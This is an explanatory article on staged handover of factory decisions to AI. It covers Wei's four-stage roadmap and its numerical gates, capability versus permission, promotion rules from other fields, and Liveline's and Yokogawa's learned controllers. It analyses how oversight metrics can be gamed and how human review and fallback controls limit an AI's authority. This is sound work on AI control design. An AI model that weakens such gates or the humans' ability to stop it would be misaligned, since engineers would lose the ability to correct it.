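# Handing factory decisions from engineers to AI in stages: milestones, thresholds and the case for numerical gates

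## What does it mean to hand factory decisions from engineers to an AI?

In a staged handover, engineers first let an artificial intelligence (AI) system suggest factory decisions or make a few small ones. They give it more authority when its record meets conditions the company set beforehand, such as 85 percent of its suggestions approved or three months without an accident. The Chinese automation engineer Jili Wei sets out a four-stage plan of this kind in *AI Autonomous Governance Factory* (2026).

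Handing factory decisions from engineers to an AI means giving the AI decision authority, which is the right to put a decision into effect without someone else's consent. A factory divides this authority among machines, software and people, and the risk of a handover depends heavily on which part the AI receives.

### One oven and the decisions around it

A reflow soldering oven sits near the end of a line that builds circuit boards. Earlier in the line, a printer spreads solder paste on the bare board and a placement machine sets the components into the paste. A conveyor then carries the board through a row of heated zones. The paste melts, at about 217 °C for common lead-free alloys, and hardens into joints as the board cools. The trip takes around five minutes. Too little heat leaves weak or open joints, and too much damages components, sometimes in ways that show only after a customer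 has used the product for months.

A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer, holds each zone at its temperature. Several times a second, it compares a sensor reading with the target value, or setpoint, and adjusts the heater power. A process engineer chooses the setpoints and the conveyor speed, which make up the recipe for a board. The engineer usually enters the recipe through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which also displays alarms and stores readings. A manufacturing execution system (MES) schedules which order runs on which line. Above it, an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system keeps the orders, stock and accounts that managers consult before they approve a new oven. In Wei's summary, the international standard IEC 62264 also stacks these systems with ERP at the top, followed by MES, SCADA and PLC.

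| Decision | Who or what makes it | How often | Can someone undo it? | Cost of a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater power in one zone | PLC | Several times a second | Yes, in the next cycle | A brief drift in temperature |
| Recipe for a board | Process engineer | For each new product, or when defects rise | The setting, yes; the boards already soldered, mostly no | A batch of bad joints, some of them hidden |
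| Which order runs next | MES, with a planner | Every few hours | Until the run starts; later, at the price of a changeover | Late deliveries, an idle line |
| Buying a new oven | Managers | Every few years | Hardly | Capital, and months of lost capacity |

A decision in a lower row can do more damage than one in a higher row. The PLC, for instance, already acts thousands of times an hour without anyone's consent. Nobody minds, because its next correction repairs a bad one and a separate over-temperature cutout (a safety function) shuts off the heaters whatever the PLC commands. The recipe is just above the PLC, and a bad one can ruin a day's production. The choice of the next order is higher still, but a poor choice mostly wastes time. Reversing a decision also doesn't always undo its effects. An engineer can restore yesterday's recipe in a minute, but nobody can cheaply re-solder the boards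 that went through under today's.

"Control of the factory" therefore consists of several kinds of authority, which a company can hand over separately. It can do this by decision class, a group of similar decisions with similar consequences. Oven setpoint changes form one class and equipment purchases another. Wei makes similar distinctions. In his proposal, the AI schedules daily operations alone, changes to equipment designs must first pass a test in a digital twin (a simulation that mirrors the real plant), and major decisions such as safety shutdowns go to a human reviewer. He also proposes merging three of the functional layers into a single AI layer. Sorting decisions into classes would then matter more, because the boundaries between the old systems would no longer keep different kinds of decisions separate.

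Handovers in the same class can still differ in how much they delegate. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, treats automation as delegation from a supervisor to a subordinate and describes three ways to delegate more. The supervisor can assign a broader task, require less approval, or release more resources. In his travel-booking example, "get me to Los Angeles on Monday" delegates more than an instruction to book a particular kind of flight on a particular site, and a subordinate with a 5,000-dollar limit has more freedom than one who must ask about anything over 100 dollars. At the oven, the task might grow from "hold zone five at 245 °C" to "keep joint defects below a given rate", and the resources from one oven to every line in the building. A company that relaxes approval and enlarges the task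 on the same day will struggle to tell which change caused any later trouble.

### From advice to acting alone

Most schemes for delegating to a machine use some version of four steps. Suppose an AI finds that a certain board would solder better with zone five a few degrees cooler.

- **The AI advises.** It displays the suggestion, and the engineer enters the change or ignores it.
- **The AI acts after approval.** It prepares the change and sends it to the oven once the engineer consents.
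- **The AI acts unless stopped.** It announces the change and makes it after, say, ten minutes, if the engineer has not cancelled.
- **The AI acts alone.** It makes the change, and the engineer may read about it in the log.

The idea goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their manipulators. No robot of the time could do such work alone, so the practical problem was how to divide it between an operator and a computer. The study's scale has ten levels, and the four steps are a coarse version of it. In the scale's best-known wording, the computer offers no help at level 1, acts if the human approves at level 5, gives the human a limited time to veto at level 6, acts and then reports at level 7, and does everything without regard to the human at level 10.

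A single number is an incomplete description because a machine can be highly automatic in one part of a job and not in another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore applied the scale separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Many soldering lines already log oven temperatures with no human involved. Software may also analyse the log automatically but leave an engineer to choose a new setpoint. Calling such an oven "70 percent autonomous" is misleading because the levels of automation for different functions cannot be meaningfully averaged.

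Miller reads Sheridan's levels as a scale of authority and adds two cautions that matter on a shop floor. The first is that acting after approval looks like advising, but the machine carries out the plan itself, so it can make an error in execution that the engineer may not see. The second is that a right to override does not guarantee that a person can step in quickly enough, or that stepping in will not itself upset the system. A ten-minute veto period is workable for a recipe change, but no veto period makes sense for heater power, which changes several times a second. In that case, a company can only let the controller act alone within limits or not use it. The speed of a decision class therefore rules out some of the steps before anyone has measured how good the AI is.

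*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives a recent version of the scale for AI agents, which are software built around one or more AI models that takes actions in some environment. It names each level after the role left to the user.

1. As an operator, the user plans and drives the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares planning and execution with the agent and can take over its work at any time.
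3. As a consultant, the user gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and executes.
4. As an approver, the user deals only with obstacles the agent cannot clear and with actions important enough to need a signature.
5. As an observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing more.

Two factories could both report that "engineers approve the AI's decisions" and mean quite different things. In one, engineers might approve every recipe change before it takes effect, which is the second of the four steps and gives the AI fairly little authority. In the other, engineers might be "approvers" in the sense used by Feng and colleagues, who see only the consequential cases while the agent decides the rest by itself. The running example in their paper is an office task, a research report on the economic effects of generative AI, where a bad draft can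 be rewritten. It is therefore safer to apply the paper's roles to a factory than to apply any judgement about which role is good enough.

A company can choose different steps for different actions within one system. *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It* (2026), an article from the Institute for Supply Management (ISM), a professional association, sorts an agent's actions into three zones. The agent proceeds with low-risk actions of a kind it has completed many times, such as routine maintenance scheduling or reordering parts within established limits. It pauses for a quick confirmation when the risk or novelty is moderate. When either is high, a person reviews the action before anything happens on the floor. Considering novelty as well as risk helps distinguish between decisions of the same class. For example, a sensible engineer would look harder at a recipe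 for a board with an unfamiliar component than at one for a board much like last month's.

### What a system can do and what it may do

People who call a system "more autonomous" often confuse what it can do with what its owner permits it to do. Companies routinely distinguish the two for their staff. A junior engineer may be able to write a recipe and still need a signature. Feng and colleagues make the same distinction for software by treating autonomy as a design decision. A developer can keep the model, tools and environment fixed and still choose how often the agent must consult someone.

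Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turn this into a procedure for their employer, the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate what a system can do on a scale from C1 to C5. That rating limits how much permission they may give it, on a scale from A1, where the system runs only when a person invokes it, to A5, where it works within policies that people set in advance and nobody supervises the steps. The reviewers then decide whether the risk is acceptable, given the possible impact, the reversibility of the actions and the safeguards. If it is not, they lower the permission, and a system that is too risky even at A1 goes back for redesign. At A3, the system may act only if it has approval, someone can reverse the action, or there is another way to limit the harm. The paper contrasts an AI's change to stored source code, which a programmer can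 undo, with commands that an agent has already generated and executed in a chemical process, which nobody can undo.

The company holds two systems' permissions below their capability ratings. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. Zheng and colleagues rate it C4 but hold it at A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data that depends on it. The other helps oil-field engineers review about 20,000 free-text reports a year. It is rated C3 but may only advise (A2), because there is no independent record to check its conclusions against and crews cannot remove wrongly sized equipment once it is installed down a well. The paper gives no error rates for either system. It is good evidence that a large firm can hold permission below capability in daily practice, but it doesn't show how many incidents this prevents.

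The ceiling is a poor fit for the oven. A PLC hardly reasons, so a strict reading would put it at C1 and A1, yet it acts all day without approval. Zheng and colleagues concede that a less capable system may have more freedom when its scope is tightly constrained. This seems the better rule for a factory, where a narrow task with hard limits can justify giving a simple device full authority.

In any staged plan, an AI's track record is evidence of its capability, but permission also depends on how bad a wrong decision would be and whether anyone could undo it, which a good record doesn't change. If engineers have accepted 500 of the AI's recipe changes in a row, they have more reason to trust the 501st, but a wrong one will still spoil the boards that pass through the oven before somebody notices.

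### Two kinds of industrial AI

"An AI" in a factory can mean two different things. One is a learned controller, which takes in measurements and outputs numbers. Engineers fit it to process data or train it in a simulation, and it then adjusts setpoints, such as lowering the temperature of oven zone five by three degrees or slowing the conveyor slightly. It outputs only a few quantities, so an engineer can set a minimum and a maximum for each. Its mistakes also tend to show up quickly, at least those that the inspection station after the oven can detect.

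A language-model agent produces text, which may be a control program, a schedule or the layout of a new line. In Wei's plan, such a system drafts equipment concepts, control scripts and line layouts, and the scripts use everyday language so that engineers can read and correct them. A program can't be kept within a minimum and maximum the way a temperature can. A fault in it can also have no effect until a rare condition occurs, such as a conveyor jam while the oven is changing recipes, and an engineer reviewing the script has to imagine that condition to find the fault.

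*Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model agents in manufacturing, describes agents that connect to a manufacturing execution system (MES) and to control systems to schedule work, optimise parameters and coordinate equipment. Ren and colleagues judge that industrial use is still at an early stage, that it often follows workflows people set in advance, and that process decisions and control are among the weak areas. One reason they give is that these models generate outputs by probability, so an unreliable decision can reach the equipment unless something checks it first.

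The boundary is not sharp, since a language-model agent can also adjust setpoints by calling an optimisation program. The form of the output matters more than the type of model when granting authority. It also affects how fast a track record builds up, because a controller may change setpoints hundreds of times a week, while a factory plans a new line perhaps once or twice a year.

### Gates, thresholds and indicators

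A gate is a rule that lets an AI move to a wider level of authority only when it meets stated conditions. A threshold is the value an indicator must reach for the gate to open. Three indicators recur, and two of them are based on proposals, which are decisions the AI has drafted but an engineer has not yet accepted, changed or rejected.

The direct approval rate is the share of reviewed proposals that engineers accept unchanged, and the rejection rate is the share they refuse. The two may not add up to 100 percent, because engineers also correct some proposals and then use them. If an AI drafts 200 recipe changes and the engineers accept 170 unchanged, correct 20 and refuse 10, the direct approval rate is 85 percent and the rejection rate is 5 percent.

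The intervention rate is how often a person overrides or stops the AI, and it means little without a unit. Suppose the AI now acts unless stopped. If it makes 1,000 setpoint changes in a week of 100 operating hours and engineers cancel 20, they have intervened in 2 percent of decisions, or once every five hours on average. Because nobody approves or rejects each proposal at this stage, the approval and rejection rates can be measured only if engineers keep reviewing a sample.

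## What do the proposed roadmaps require at each stage?

Wei's factory roadmap sets a threshold for each of these three indicators but doesn't state how many decisions an AI must make before the figures count. Proposals for software releases, office work and automated laboratories supply some of the missing details. Nearly all of these roadmaps have not been put into practice. Two include a pilot, but neither pilot tested the roadmap's rule for promoting an AI.

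### Four stages and their milestones

Wei posted the roadmap as a preprint on 27 June 2026, before peer review. He calls it a prospective review, and it contains no experiments or simulations.

The proposed factory has two kinds of production line. A universal line uses general-purpose robots to make prototypes and build the factory's own machines. A standard line makes the finished product in volume. For each new product, the universal line makes a prototype and records data from every step. The AI uses the data to choose equipment and plan a layout, and the universal line then builds the special machines. Robots assemble these into a standard line and test it in simulation before production starts. The AI should eventually run this prototype-to-production loop alone.

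| Stage | What the AI does | What engineers do | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | Learns from drawings, parts lists, specifications and control scripts | Supply their knowledge as training data | Correct control scripts for at least 80 percent of standard production scenarios, and a knowledge base that covers all registered equipment |
| 2. Human-AI co-governance | Drafts equipment concepts, control scripts and line layouts | Review each proposal and send back corrections | Direct approval rate over 85 percent, and three months in a row without a production accident caused by an AI design defect |
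| 3. AI leads | Makes the decisions, though engineers can still step in | Deliberately intervene less | Intervention rate below 5 percent and rejection rate below 15 percent |
| 4. Autonomous governance | Runs the whole production system | Set goals and limits from outside the daily work | Six months in a row of the prototype-to-production loop without human intervention, with key results at least equal to the best human-run plants in the industry |

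In Stage 2, engineers still review every proposal. Wei wants this review because, he notes, the tests of large AI models he relies on took place in laboratories, without common disturbances such as sudden changes in lighting or irregular incoming material.

He also uses the gates to answer the objection that AI is not reliable enough to run a factory. He argues that a factory is a controlled place and produces fewer strange situations than an open road, and that item-by-item review, six months without intervention and physical safeguards would together deal with the remaining risk. This answer holds only if the gates would stop an unreliable system.

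He doesn't expect a quick handover. His research plan runs for about eight years, and he would spend most of that time building the governance software and stress-testing it in simulation. He matches that period roughly to the first two stages. He also allows that a factory could reach the same end without going through four stages.

### What the thresholds leave open

At stage 1, someone has to decide which production scenarios are standard and which scripts are correct, but Wei doesn't say who. A company could list ten routine scenarios, leave out conveyor jams and sensor failures, and pass with eight correct scripts.

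Stage 2 has one approval rate for all proposals, although the AI drafts very different things. Suppose it submits 180 small script changes and 20 line layouts, and engineers accept 171 of the script changes unchanged but only 4 of the layouts. The direct approval rate is 175 out of 200, or 87.5 percent, so the AI passes even though engineers corrected or refused four out of five layouts. A separate rate for each decision class would prevent this.

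If the rejection threshold at stage 3 covers the same proposals as the approval threshold at stage 2, it adds nothing, and the intervention rate is the only new requirement. Stage 2 requires engineers to approve more than 85 percent of proposals directly, which leaves less than 15 percent to correct or refuse, so refusals alone must already be below 15 percent. The stage 3 threshold is the looser of the two. An AI whose engineers correct 40 percent of its proposals and refuse 10 percent would meet it, but its direct approval rate would be only 50 percent, far below what stage 2 requires.

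The intervention rate has no unit, which makes it hard to combine with the rejection rate. If rejecting a decision counts as an intervention, an intervention rate below 5 percent already keeps rejections below 5 percent, and the 15 percent limit is again redundant. The two thresholds can make sense together if engineers no longer review every decision. For example, if the AI makes 1,000 decisions and engineers review 200 and reject 28, they have rejected 14 percent of the decisions they reviewed but intervened in only 2.8 percent of all decisions. But a company could then halve its intervention rate by reviewing half as many decisions. Engineers in Stage 3 are also told to intervene less, so a falling rate may show only that they followed the instruction.

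Wei makes the six-month test the milestone of stage 4 when he describes the stages, but puts it in stage 3 when he answers the reliability objection. The difference matters a great deal because stage 4 begins when the company grants the AI full authority over production. Putting the test in stage 3 is clearly safer, because the AI must then run for six months without intervention before it receives that authority. If the test belongs to stage 4, the AI receives full authority once engineers intervene in fewer than 5 percent of its decisions, and the company learns only over the next six months whether it can run without intervention.

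Six months may also cover very few complete loops. In a thought experiment, Wei estimates that a smartwatch could go from prototype to mass production in two or three months under ideal conditions, down from about eight. Even at that pace, a factory would finish only two or three loops during the test.

"Without human intervention" needs a definition too, because Wei still sends safety shutdowns to a human reviewer. If such a review happens in the fifth month, the factory has either failed the test or used an unstated exception. The rule should explicitly exempt these reviews. Otherwise, managers who want to pass the test have a reason to avoid necessary shutdowns.

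None of the milestones includes a sample size, so an approval rate of 86 percent counts the same over 50 proposals as over 5,000. Three months without an accident also count the same whether a line runs one shift a week or continuously. Wei bases the thresholds on laboratory pass rates, earlier factory projects and takeover rates of other autonomous systems, and concedes that they still need testing across industries and factory sizes.

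The roadmap also lacks a rule for returning to an earlier stage. Wei does consider what happens if AI models never become reliable enough to pass stage 3. The factory would keep its digitised knowledge, script platform and review procedure, and people would go on making the decisions with AI assistance. But a company also needs a plan for a system that reaches stage 4 and then gets worse.

His risk controls come closest to such a plan. They rely on an index of equipment health, material stocks and variation in quality. As the index passes successive limits, the AI layer samples and simulates more often, then slows production to 70 percent of its normal pace, then shuts down some stations. These steps reduce the factory's output but leave the AI with the same authority to make decisions. The AI layer also triggers them itself, which is a weakness if the AI is causing the problem.

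### From approval rates to audits

Two months after the roadmap, Wei's *AI Autonomous Governance* proposed a different basis for promotion, called "governance loop maturity". In this loop, the system reviews an action before taking it, monitors it while it happens, and examines the result afterwards. At the oven, the AI would check a recipe change against temperature limits, watch for defects as boards come through, and revise its rules after any bad batch.

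Each part must reach a minimum level, and a system fails if one is missing. Assessors then check four conditions:

- **Transparency:** outsiders can understand why the system acted.
- **Auditability:** an independent party can examine its records.
- **Intervenability:** people can suspend it, correct it or take its authority away.
- **Traceability of responsibility:** investigators can trace harm to a responsible person or organisation.

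This paper proposes three tiers instead of four stages. In the first, the AI only advises. In the second, it acts alone within clearly defined, low-risk areas. In the third, it manages most of its own behaviour within limits set by people. To move up, the AI needs a complete record without major violations at its current tier and a pass from auditors with no stake in the system. The auditors must also stage violations to see whether the monitoring reacts, because clean logs don't prove that it would. The basis for each promotion must then be made public.

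Wei attaches numbers to the four conditions. For example, the system should produce a decision trace for every action with a significant impact, and its stated reasons should match the trace at least 90 percent of the time. Operators should keep high-risk logs for five years, and an emergency stop should take effect within ten seconds. He calls these values illustrative and leaves the real ones to whoever authorises the system. That is sensible because the safe limit depends on the action. Ten seconds is fast enough to cancel a recipe change but far too slow to stop a robot arm from hitting someone.

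Under the June milestones, an AI gains authority mainly because engineers agree with its decisions, while under the August criterion it does so because outsiders can inspect it and people can stop it. The change addresses an omission, since a high approval rate doesn't show that anyone could stop the AI in time. But the August criterion sets no minimum for how often the AI must be right, so a factory would need both kinds of evidence. An AI could explain every recipe change, keep perfect logs, stop on command and still recommend mediocre recipes.

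The August paper also supplies the missing rules for demotion. The AI can be moved to a lower tier for any of four reasons: failed audits, frequent rule violations, failed monitoring tests or a major incident. It loses all authority if demotion to the lowest tier doesn't solve the problem.

Deciding when an AI is ready to move to the next stage is harder. Wei leaves the weights for the three parts of the loop to later research. His one worked example is a typical 2025 coding agent, an AI that writes and tests software, and he rates all three parts "partially present". The rating identifies weaknesses, such as the lack of any check on whether a goal is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the agent may move up, and two honest assessors could disagree. The paper is a conceptual study of AI systems in general, so a factory would still have to work out what the paper's tests and limits mean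 on the shop floor.

### Gates from other fields

Other papers give more specific promotion rules, though not for factories. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes four "trust tiers" for AI agents that help test and release software. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) deals with agents that learn a particular professional's way of working. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) presents the Human-AI Integration Framework, which is for office teams that share tasks with AI and is designed to fit into ordinary project planning. *Safe-SDL* (2026) is a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, where an AI plans experiments and robots carry them out.

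| Proposal | Field | Condition for moving up | Amount of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baqar and colleagues | Software deployment | 85 percent accurate recommendations, then 90 percent agreement with human approvers, then 95 percent success with no policy violations | 30 decisions, then 50 actions, then 100 deployments |
| Weber and Taneja | Professional work | A falling correction rate that is below a set limit, a quality test where one exists, and a person's authorization | Windows of equal size, with the size left open |
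| Bara | Office teams | An error rate below a set limit, no critical errors, and enough capacity to check the work | At least 3, then 5, then 8 work cycles |
| *Safe-SDL* | Automated laboratories | No safety incidents | "Typically hundreds" of successful operations |

#### Software deployment

Baqar and colleagues specify the number of cases for each percentage threshold. At the lowest tier, the agent only makes recommendations, and at least 26 out of 30 must be correct before it may act with approval. After 45 agreements in 50 actions, it may act alone within narrow limits, for example by reversing a faulty release that has reached no more than 20 percent of user traffic. At the top tier, it may act fully on its own, with continuous audits and an off switch.

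The thresholds rise from 85 to 90 to 95 percent, but each gate uses a different measure, so the figures don't show steady improvement in the same skill. At the first gate, experts judge the recommendations. The next gate measures how often human approvers agree, and the last measures how often deployments succeed. This order is reasonable because the agent has to show real results before it gets the most freedom.

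A factory could borrow these counts for frequent decisions such as recipe changes, but not for rare ones such as designing a new line. A plant that designs one or two lines a year would need 50 to 100 years to collect 100 cases.

#### Professional work

Weber and Taneja grant authority separately for each skill, much as a factory might grant it for each decision class. They divide an agent's outputs into windows of equal size and calculate a correction rate for each:

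ρ(W) = outputs in window W that needed a human correction ÷ all outputs in window W

If engineers count refusals as corrections, this is simply 100 percent minus the direct approval rate, and Wei's 85 percent corresponds to a correction rate of 15 percent. After an initial period in which the agent only observes, it can move up a tier when all of these conditions hold:

1. The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier: ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃).
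2. The correction rate is at or below a fixed limit: ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ.
3. If there is a validated way to score quality, a set share of the outputs reaches an acceptable score.
4. A person has explicitly authorised the promotion.

Suppose engineers review recipe proposals in windows of 50, and the limit on corrections is 10 percent. They correct 12 proposals in the first window, then 9, 7 and 4 in the next three, so the correction rate falls from 24 to 8 percent. The AI now meets the first two conditions, but it still acts under the old rules until someone signs off on the change.

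If the improvement condition is read literally, an AI that never needed correction could never move up, because its correction rate cannot fall below zero. An AI with a steady rate of 2 percent would pass or fail mostly by chance, depending on which of the two windows contained more errors. A company could drop the condition for any system already well below the limit.

Weber and Taneja's required signature is more useful. Wei's June roadmap doesn't name anyone to approve the move to the next stage, so a reader could assume that meeting the numerical thresholds is enough. Weber and Taneja also require the thresholds to be met, but they leave the final decision to a person, who may know something the correction rate doesn't reflect, such as a new product or an engineer's departure. They warn that corrections can fall because reviewers have stopped looking carefully, and they recommend planting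 occasional errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

#### Office teams

Bara first has a team rate how well defined the task is, how easily someone can check the result, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has done such work before. These ratings set the most authority the AI can have. Where an error would have serious legal, financial or safety consequences, people must always fully review the AI's work before delivery, even if the AI has a mature record and the task is easy to check. Wei's June milestones set no such limit.

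For less dangerous tasks, the AI can move from assisting a person to producing work that people review in full. At the next tier, people check only a sample, starting at 20 percent, and at the last tier they mostly handle exceptions. These three steps take at least three, five and eight cycles, which adds up to at least 32 weeks for a team that plans its work in two-week cycles. A cycle is a poor measure of evidence because it can contain 2 tasks or 50. Bara also doesn't give a figure for the permitted error rate.

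His most practical condition is that a team may promote the AI only if it has the time and people to carry out the checks for the new tier. A factory that moves to sampling without assigning anyone to examine the samples has in effect stopped checking.

#### Automated laboratories

*Safe-SDL* covers laboratories, the nearest physical counterpart to factories. It has six levels, from full human control at level 0 to full AI independence at level 5, which it describes as out of reach for current systems. At level 2, the AI runs experiments while people watch continuously. At level 3, it works alone within strict operating limits, with a person on standby. The system should move from level 2 to level 3 after an incident-free history, "typically hundreds of successful operations", rather than on a timetable. An incident sends the system back automatically.

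It is unclear what counts as one operation. Hundreds of pipette transfers might take a day, while hundreds of complete chemical syntheses might take a year. An incident-free record also includes mistakes that nobody noticed. The same paper recounts a case in which an AI-directed synthesis produced an unwanted by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The standard measurement couldn't tell them apart, so the system continued and ended with a mixture. Until someone discovered the error, every step would have looked successful.

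### Which of these rules has anyone tested?

Baqar and colleagues come closest to a trial, describing a web application's move to an AI-assisted release process. The agent spent two weeks making recommendations, two weeks acting with approval and four weeks acting alone within limits, but never reached the top tier. It therefore moved up on a schedule, and the account does not show that it had reached the required 30 decisions or 50 actions when it did.

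The reported results weaken the case further. Baqar and colleagues call them representative but "anonymized/simulated". People overrode the agent in 12.6 percent of cases according to the paper's table, but 14.3 percent according to its text. If an override counts as disagreement, people agreed with the agent about 86 or 87 percent of the time, which is below the 90 percent it needed to start acting alone. Agreement may have been higher during the two weeks of approvals, but the paper gives no separate figure for them.

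Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot with 40 to 60 prompts in each arm. One AI model wrote answers and another scored them. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system received structured material on a professional's methods. This is some evidence that such preparation improves the output, at least as scored by another model. No agent moved up a tier, so the pilot provides no evidence about the promotion rule.

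The remaining rules are proposals. Bara demonstrates his with an invented six-person software team and calls the cycle counts "reasoned estimates". *Safe-SDL* recommends an incident-free history, but its case studies mainly illustrate other safeguards, such as simulating a chemical reaction before running it. Wei's milestones have not been tested in a trial.

A direct test of a gate would keep AI systems that passed it and others that narrowly missed it under full review, then compare how many serious errors each group made. If the groups did equally badly, the gate would be worthless. Neither pilot made this comparison. Baqar and colleagues suggest an easier first step: replaying at least 100 past incidents to see what the agent would have done. A factory could do the same with its production logs, but it would also need a reliable simulation, because the logs only record how boards turned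 out under the recipes actually used.

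## What has happened where factories let AI control production?

Companies have let learned controllers act directly on production equipment for several years, almost always on a small part of the process, such as two valves on a distillation column. They report steadier processes and lower energy use. None has published an approval rate, intervention rate or incident record that the AI had to meet before they gave it control. The companies relied on simulations, tests against past data, the judgement of experienced operators, and conventional controls that could take over at any moment.

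Language-model agents are further behind, and the clearest published case of them changing settings on real equipment comes from a research plant. Most of the evidence on learned controllers comes from the companies that sell or run them.

### Liveline's controllers in automotive plants

Liveline Technologies, a Michigan company, has run learned controllers in several automotive plants since 2023. Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026) give an unusually full account of the system in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*. They all work for Liveline, which also funded the research.

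The plants process polymers. A controller adjusts settings such as barrel temperatures and screw speed, which affect the temperature of the melted polymer and the dimensions of the finished part. Liveline keeps two models for each product on each line. One is a digital twin that uses the last 120 steps of sensor readings to predict the next 30 steps of output. The other is the controller, which is trained by reinforcement learning. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually learns to choose those that score well. It trains on the digital twin, so its early mistakes don't spoil any parts. The reward falls as a predicted output moves away from its target, and falls further if the output leaves the permitted range.

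Liveline manages more than 200 of these pairs across 10 production lines. The models go out of date as raw materials vary, tools wear and the seasons change the air in the building. A program called the Conductor reviews them every week and retrains those that need it, on average 3.2 times per product per quarter. Worsening performance triggers about a third of the retraining, and changes to equipment or the process trigger the rest.

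A new controller goes through four checks before it runs a line:

1. Software examines the training data. A data set needs at least 1,000 samples, and its readings must overlap sufficiently with the permitted range of each output. Between 8 and 12 percent of data sets fail.
2. Several candidate digital twins predict production runs that Liveline held back from their training. The best goes forward if it is accurate enough. If not, the software selects new data and tries once more.
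3. Several candidate controllers train on the winning twin and then face a backtest, which uses past production data to score the settings each would have chosen.
4. The best controller must outperform the one already in use and also meet fixed minimum values.

Gu and colleagues report that 78 percent of retrained models pass backtesting. If no learned controller passes, the line runs on a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a simpler, proven device that corrects a process according to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. This fallback controller runs in parallel all the time. It takes over if the learned controller fails, becomes unavailable or suggests a setting outside the permitted range, or if someone overrides it. It has taken over while Liveline was changing models, and in one early deployment where the learned settings went beyond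 what operators were comfortable with. Production continued each time.

Liveline's backtests are gates with numerical thresholds, but they check whether one version of a controller can do a job of fixed size, whereas Wei's milestones determine whether the AI may take on a larger job. Passing fifty backtests gives a Liveline product line no more authority than passing one. The backtests also show that roughly one retrained model in five is unfit for use, even in a system that has been in production for years. A factory that retrains its AI therefore can't assume that the old version's record applies to the new one.

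#### How much better are the learned controllers?

Gu and colleagues measure the results with the process capability index, Cpk. It compares the variation in a process with the distance between its average and the nearest permitted limit:

Cpk = the smaller of (U − μ) ÷ 3σ and (μ − L) ÷ 3σ

Here U and L are the upper and lower limits, μ is the average, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose a rubber seal must be between 9.7 and 10.3 mm wide, and the standard deviation is 0.05 mm. If the average is 10.0 mm, Cpk is 0.3 ÷ 0.15, or 2. If the average drifts to 10.1 mm, the upper limit is 0.2 mm away and Cpk drops to 1.33. At a Cpk of 1, about 3 in 1,000 parts from a centred process with a bell-shaped spread would fall outside the limits.

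| How the line runs | Average Cpk | Nearest limit, in standard deviations from the average | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled | 2.63 | 7.9 | 7% |
| Tuned PID controller | 3.05 | 9.2 | 0% |
| Learned controller | 3.37 to 3.81 | 10.1 to 11.4 | 0% |

Liveline emphasises that the learned controllers raised Cpk by 28 to 45 percent over uncontrolled operation. For a plant that already has a well-tuned PID controller, the relevant figure is the 10 to 25 percent gain over PID control. The PID controller alone raised Cpk by 16 percent and removed the constraint violations, so conventional control supplied a good part of the benefit. At a Cpk above 3, ordinary variation should cause almost no defects, so a further increase mostly gives the plant room to tighten its limits or absorb a disturbance.

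The comparison also depends on simulation, because Gu and colleagues compare all three methods on identical production runs, and a physical run can happen only once, under one controller. They state that the figures for uncontrolled runs come from the digital twin, using the settings observed in production. On average, the twins predict the direction of a change correctly 78 percent of the time. The 28 to 45 percent gain is therefore measured against a modelled baseline, which makes it weaker evidence than a measured drop in scrap.

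Liveline attributes no safety incidents to its learned controllers. That is encouraging after about three years, but Gu and colleagues don't state how many hours the controllers ran, so readers can't calculate an incident rate. They acknowledge that the figures come from internal dashboards that no outside party has audited.

#### A penalty for departing from operators' settings

Liveline doesn't simply choose the controller with the best predicted performance. It uses this score:

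Score = 0.3 × reward + 0.2 × Cpk − 0.5 × setpoint deviation

The setpoint deviation, which has the largest weight, is the size of the average difference between the settings the controller suggests and those used in past production. Suppose all three quantities run from 0 to 1. Controller A has a reward of 0.8, a Cpk of 0.9 and a deviation of 0.1, so its score is 0.24 + 0.18 − 0.05, or 0.37. Controller B performs better, with a reward of 0.9 and a Cpk of 1.0, but it departs from past settings by 0.4. Its score is 0.27, so Liveline would deploy A.

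The reason is that operators override a controller they distrust, and its theoretical advantage is then lost. Liveline chose the weights using records of what operators accepted at one plant, then applied the same weights elsewhere. It also ran a six-month trial at one plant without the penalty. Operators overrode 23 percent of the deployed policies (the learned rules that turn sensor readings into settings), even though every policy had met the accuracy and Cpk thresholds.

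The trial covered only 15 policies, and 23 percent isn't a possible share of 15, because three policies would be 20 percent and four would be 27 percent. Gu and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. They also give no override rate for the same plant with the penalty switched on, so the trial can't show how many overrides the penalty prevents. It does suggest that operators sometimes reject a controller that passes every technical test. That doesn't mean the operators were right, because a controller can depart from past practice and still control the plant well.

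The formula can also hide errors if a company copies it literally, because it averages the differences before removing their sign. A controller that runs a barrel five degrees too hot half the time and five degrees too cool the other half has an average deviation of zero. Averaging the absolute differences would fix this.

### Yokogawa's controllers in a chemical plant and a gas plant

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, has moved an AI from advising to directly controlling equipment at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi. Yokogawa (2022) announced that its reinforcement-learning software had run a distillation column there for 35 days. The plant then belonged to JSR, which later sold the business that became ENEOS Materials.

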